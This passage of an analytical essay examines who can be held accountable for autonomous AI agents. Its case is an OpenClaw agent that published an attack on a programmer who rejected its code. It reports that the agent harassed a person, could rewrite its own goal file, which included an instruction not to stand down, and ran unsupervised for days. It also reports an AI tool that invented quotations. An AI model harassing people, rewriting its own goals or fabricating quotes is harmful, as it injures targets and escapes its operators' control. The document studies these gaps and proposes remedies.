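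OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a "soul" file, which the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human did it all. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, so investigators would have difficulty improving on his estimates.

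The table applies Bovens's seven elements before and after the operator's statement.

| Element | First six days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | A forum, made up of Shambaugh and other programmers, but no actor | An actor without a name |
| Obligation | None | None: the operator chose when to speak and what to say |
| Explanation and justification | None | Partial: nothing on why the agent kept running after the attack |
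| The actor's own conduct | Not covered | Covered, but nobody can verify it |
| Questions | Only to the agent | The operator could ignore them |
| Judgement | Divided public opinion | Public opinion, now about the operator as well |
| Consequences | None for the operator | The end of the experiment, but no damage to the operator's own name |

At first, every later element failed because the actor was missing, except for public judgement, which had no person to target. The statement fixed some of this, but there was still no obligation, and the consequences barely affected the operator.

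The same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error in a statement, on which more than 1,300 people commented. The reporter also apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working properly. Like the first falsehood, this one came from AI, but readers knew which publication and reporter to blame, and both had reputations to lose.

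### Twenty conditions and how removable they are

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, treat the matplotlib incident as an example of a general problem. They ask when accountability is out of reach "regardless of effort", a condition they call constitutive AI unaccountability. Being accountable, in their view, is a role like that of a company director. Knowing how to run a company does not make someone a director, because an institution has to give the role to somebody it expects to be capable of it. A forum therefore has nobody to call to account if nobody who could fill the role is available.

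They built their framework in three stages. A database search in March 2026 found 472 publications. After narrowing these down and adding papers from citations, they had 15 to analyse. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals: 13 technical, seven legal and seven with a broader social perspective. Finally, they turned the results into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw.

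The framework groups 20 conditions into nine categories. Nguyen and colleagues think some conditions are harder to remove than others. In the table, a condition is "practical" if existing measures could remove it, "theoretical" if removing it would take new rules or incentives, and "impossible" if no arrangement could remove it.

| Category | Conditions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads within an organisation, between organisations, or through agents that create more agents; powerful companies escape the rules | 1 practical, 3 theoretical |
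| Sanction incapacity | The actor is not a legal person; it is not a natural person; people simply assert that nobody can punish it | 2 impossible, 1 theoretical |
| Regulatory gap | The law is unclear or fragmented; practitioners do not know the standards | 1 partly impossible, 1 theoretical |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain the system's output; nobody can trace it to a source | 1 practical, 1 theoretical |
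| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand or feel consequences | 1 impossible |
| Temporal rationalization | The system is too fast to oversee; oversight decays as people and models change | 2 theoretical |
| Accountability displacement | Companies shift blame; people defer to the machine; people treat it as a person; the person in charge lacks authority | 1 practical, 3 between practical and theoretical |
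| Ideological rationalization | Companies present AI as inevitable or ungovernable | 1 theoretical |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit comes before accountability | 1 theoretical |

Nissenbaum's four barriers are among the removable conditions. Only three of the 20 conditions are wholly impossible to repair, and all three concern the AI system itself. Rating the law as partly impossible to repair is odd, because a parliament can pass a law where none exists.

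Nguyen and colleagues also found eight links between categories, keeping a link only if at least three passages in the papers or interviews supported it. For example, when several organisations share a system, its output is harder to trace and each can more easily blame another. Commercial secrecy adds to the confusion, and a system nobody understands is harder to supervise at speed. One link is a matter of logic, since punishing a system achieves nothing if it cannot experience consequences. The links show how people in the field think these problems reinforce each other, but do not measure cause and effect.

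One team member coded all the interviews, although the others reviewed the categories in regular meetings. The interviews came from a broader project, so the interviewers had not designed their questions to cover all these conditions. One of the two conditions that came up only in the interviews was practitioners' ignorance of the standards that apply to them, with 20 coded passages. This is a useful warning to regulators, because adding another standard will not help practitioners who don't know about the existing ones.

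### Seventeen conditions in one agent

Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions for OpenClaw. They found no evidence of people deferring to the agent's judgement, of anyone claiming that it was too complex to govern, or of commercial pressure. Their sources, all public, were the project's documentation, Shambaugh's account of the incident and a security analysis. They acknowledge that the high count may partly reflect their choice of OpenClaw, which they consider the most autonomous agent with public documentation.

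Some of the 17 conclusions are debatable. The operator could switch off this agent, and eventually did, but one conclusion is that the person formally responsible could not intervene, because OpenClaw has no central off switch. One person ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but another conclusion is that responsibility had spread within an organisation, because hundreds of people contribute to OpenClaw. Shambaugh had recognised the agent as an AI before it attacked him, but a third conclusion is that users could not clearly tell it from a human.

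The count mixes up the OpenClaw project with one agent built with it. A project with hundreds of volunteers may have nobody who can answer for everything done with its software, just as a kitchen knife manufacturer cannot answer for every stabbing, but someone may still be able to answer for a particular agent.

### The argument step by step

The case for unaccountable agents has four premises and a conclusion:

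1. An accountable actor must be able to explain its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences.
2. An AI agent cannot do these things.
3. In some deployments, no person or organisation can do them on the agent's behalf.
4. Nothing anyone does within such a deployment will produce a person or organisation who can.
5. Therefore no forum can hold anyone to account for what the agent does.

The first premise follows from Bovens's definition. The second is plausible for today's agents, and all three impossible conditions support it. But the refund agent cannot meet those conditions either. It is not a legal person, a natural person or capable of remorse, yet four companies can still answer for it. The second premise therefore does not undermine accountability unless the third is also true.

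The matplotlib incident does not establish the third premise. Nguyen and colleagues write that the operator was unidentifiable for over a week, but the operator was only unidentified, and nobody had tried very hard to change that. GitHub, a Microsoft company, hosted both the agent's code account and its blog, and companies that sell access to models usually know who pays. An American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order such companies to disclose what they know. A court might have refused, or the companies might have had only a throwaway email address, but according to Nguyen and colleagues' table, nobody invoked or considered a legal remedy.

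They also point out that OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability. A licence sets terms between a project and its users, and Shambaugh had not agreed to those terms by rejecting some code. The disclaimer alone therefore does not settle whether OpenClaw's volunteers were liable to him, though he would still have had difficulty showing that they owed him a duty.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues more generally that the responsibility gap created by AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. Much of the matplotlib incident is a problem of many hands. The operator could answer for poor supervision, the model providers for models that would write the attack, and OpenClaw's developers for a default soul file that includes the line "You're becoming someone." These are narrower outcomes of the kind Thompson recommends.

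The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. If GitHub had checked who ran automated accounts, a court could have obtained the operator's name, but Nguyen and colleagues would count the check as a change to the deployment, not an effort within it. They accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible, and that the size of the necessary change varies. They also observe that forums with the power to demand information can still act where secrecy has blocked public scrutiny. Their framework therefore gives a reason to build such forums.

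A better example for the third premise would be an agent that really has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps working after its owner is gone. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of agents running themselves on poorly monitored computers. Neither case is documented, but the objection would hold for such agents as far as an operator is concerned. The company whose computers they ran on could still answer for letting them run.

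### Registration, platform duties and identity checks

Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to be identified, make operators liable, let people trace an agent's owner, and require platforms to enforce these measures. Technical identifiers for agents already exist, so the harder problem is getting operators to attach their names to those identifiers.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare identifying who is behind an agent to the identity checks that banks carry out on their customers. They argue that a voluntary scheme would disappoint because even people who mean no harm risk liability by running an agent, and so have a reason to keep it untraceable. Srinivasan wants legislators to require traceability before harm occurs and courts have to improvise.

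A draft US bill would address part of this problem. Senator Mark Warner released the draft, called the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the standards agency NIST would identify open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration status and actions, or develop them where none exist. Certification by a recognised body would create a presumption of company compliance that others could rebut.

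The table compares four changes that could have made a difference to Shambaugh.

| Change | Effect in the matplotlib case | How to avoid it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators register their agents | A court could have obtained the operator's name | Run the agent unregistered | Hobbyists must register before they experiment |
| Platforms check who runs automated accounts | GitHub would have known the name | Pass the agent off as a human | Human users may have to identify themselves too |
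| Model providers and server hosts check their customers | Several companies would have known the name | Run a downloaded model on a private computer | More companies hold identity documents that can leak |
| Agents pay a deposit with each contribution | The operator would have lost money | Pass the agent off as a human | It penalises the operator without producing an explanation |

The deposit resembles a proposal by a reader of Shambaugh's blog to charge agents about $100 for each contribution. It would protect anonymity better than the others, but a wealthy harasser could pay it.

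It makes more sense to have identities checked by the platforms where agents interact with strangers than by OpenClaw or its volunteers. A developer could then share and modify agent software freely, and would have to identify herself only when connecting an agent to a platform that other people use. A check built into OpenClaw itself would not work, because anyone can download open-source code and delete the check. Making the volunteers responsible for every user would be worse, because they have no staff to check identities and some would probably stop publishing their work.

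Light checks on who owns an agent already exist. Moltbook, a social network for agents, asks owners to verify themselves by posting a message on X, as a screenshot published by Willison shows. The matplotlib agent's operator said it had spent time on Moltbook, but Shambaugh still did not know the operator's name. A link to a social media account does little to identify an owner if that account is also anonymous.

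A stricter check threatens people who have good reasons to hide, such as programmers who work under pseudonyms because they fear an employer, a government or a stalker. An operator can present an agent as a person, so a platform that wanted to catch every agent would have to check every human. It could check fewer people by asking for identification only when an account behaves like software. A person cannot work at regular intervals for 59 hours, as the agent MJ Rathbun did. Operators could evade the rule by making their agents pause at night, but it would catch careless ones like MJ Rathbun's, who apparently made no effort to hide the agent's working hours.

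The platform could keep the names it collects sealed and disclose one only when a court or regulator ordered it to. Shambaugh would then have had to persuade a judge that he had a serious complaint, and other programmers would have stayed anonymous. This protects privacy less than collecting no names, because a hacker could steal the names and a hostile government could demand them.

Registration would do little against a determined criminal. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an anonymous user whose agent hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. He would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, but a court would first have to find the user. He would extend the same liability to the people the agent hires. They are much easier to find, but each may know only that somebody paid them to deliver a parcel, so they could become a moral crumple zone,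 taking the blame for a user who disappears. Platforms can refuse unregistered agents, which protects potential victims but does not make anyone answer for earlier harm.

### Whether the agent itself could answer

If forums cannot always reach a human, they could perhaps deal with the agent. Arbel and colleagues think this will be necessary even when the human is easy to find. They ask readers to imagine that the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable after one of its employees went on a killing spree. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, while the employee could have chosen not to kill. People who run agents are often in the company's position, because they cannot review every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of using it.

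Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Every action in its name would need a secure digital certificate, which the managing AI could share with other agents in limited form. A claimant could use the certificate to find the owners. Paying damages would leave an A-corp with less money and computing power, which an agent needs whatever its goals are. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the AI systems in charge to take precautions and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their money and close.

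Other philosophers have reached a similar position by comparing AI systems with organisations. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites Christian List's view that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as companies and other group agents do.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that legal personhood would not make an AI system accountable, because the system cannot experience punishment. One of their interviewees compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner. The matplotlib agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. Krook also finds holding agents criminally responsible unsatisfying in practice.

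The objection about punishment is too strong. A company cannot feel remorse either, but Bovens treats it as an actor. Arbel and colleagues need to show only that losing resources changes what an AI system does. That may be true of some future agents, but their argument is theoretical, with no A-corp to observe. The matplotlib agent would have been a poor candidate for such punishment because it had no money of its own, it could rewrite the file that described its goals, and its operator could delete it and start another.

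An A-corp would have helped Shambaugh mainly because the law would require it to have identifiable owners. A register of operators would make operators identifiable without making anything a legal person. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would avoid both, unless platforms and computing companies refused to deal with unregistered agents. An A-corp would also give the AI itself an incentive, but that matters more for agents that run for years and control substantial assets.

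*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) gives a deeper reason to doubt that an agent can answer for itself. Philosophers usually trace the responsibility gap to people's inability to foresee or control what a machine does. Vallor and Vierkant call this explanation a red herring, because cognitive science shows that people often do not know why they act and have less control over their own behaviour than they suppose. We still hold one another responsible, partly because blame and praise help people govern their own conduct better.

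Their concern is that people and AI systems are not equally vulnerable to each other. People can hurt and shame each other, which gives them a reason to care about each other's judgements. An AI system can affect a person deeply without being vulnerable to that person in return. Shambaugh's reputation and standing among other programmers were at stake, while the agent had nothing comparable to lose. Fining an A-corp would cause it a financial loss but would not expose it to the disapproval of the person it had harmed. The fine might be enough if accountability only has to deter, but if it also has to develop a sense of responsibility, there must be someone capable of having one.

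The matplotlib agent's operator was capable of feeling, but anonymity protected them from nearly everything that usually makes people careful about what they publish, and they let the agent run for six days after the attack. A platform or a court can remove that anonymity, unlike the agent's lack of feeling.
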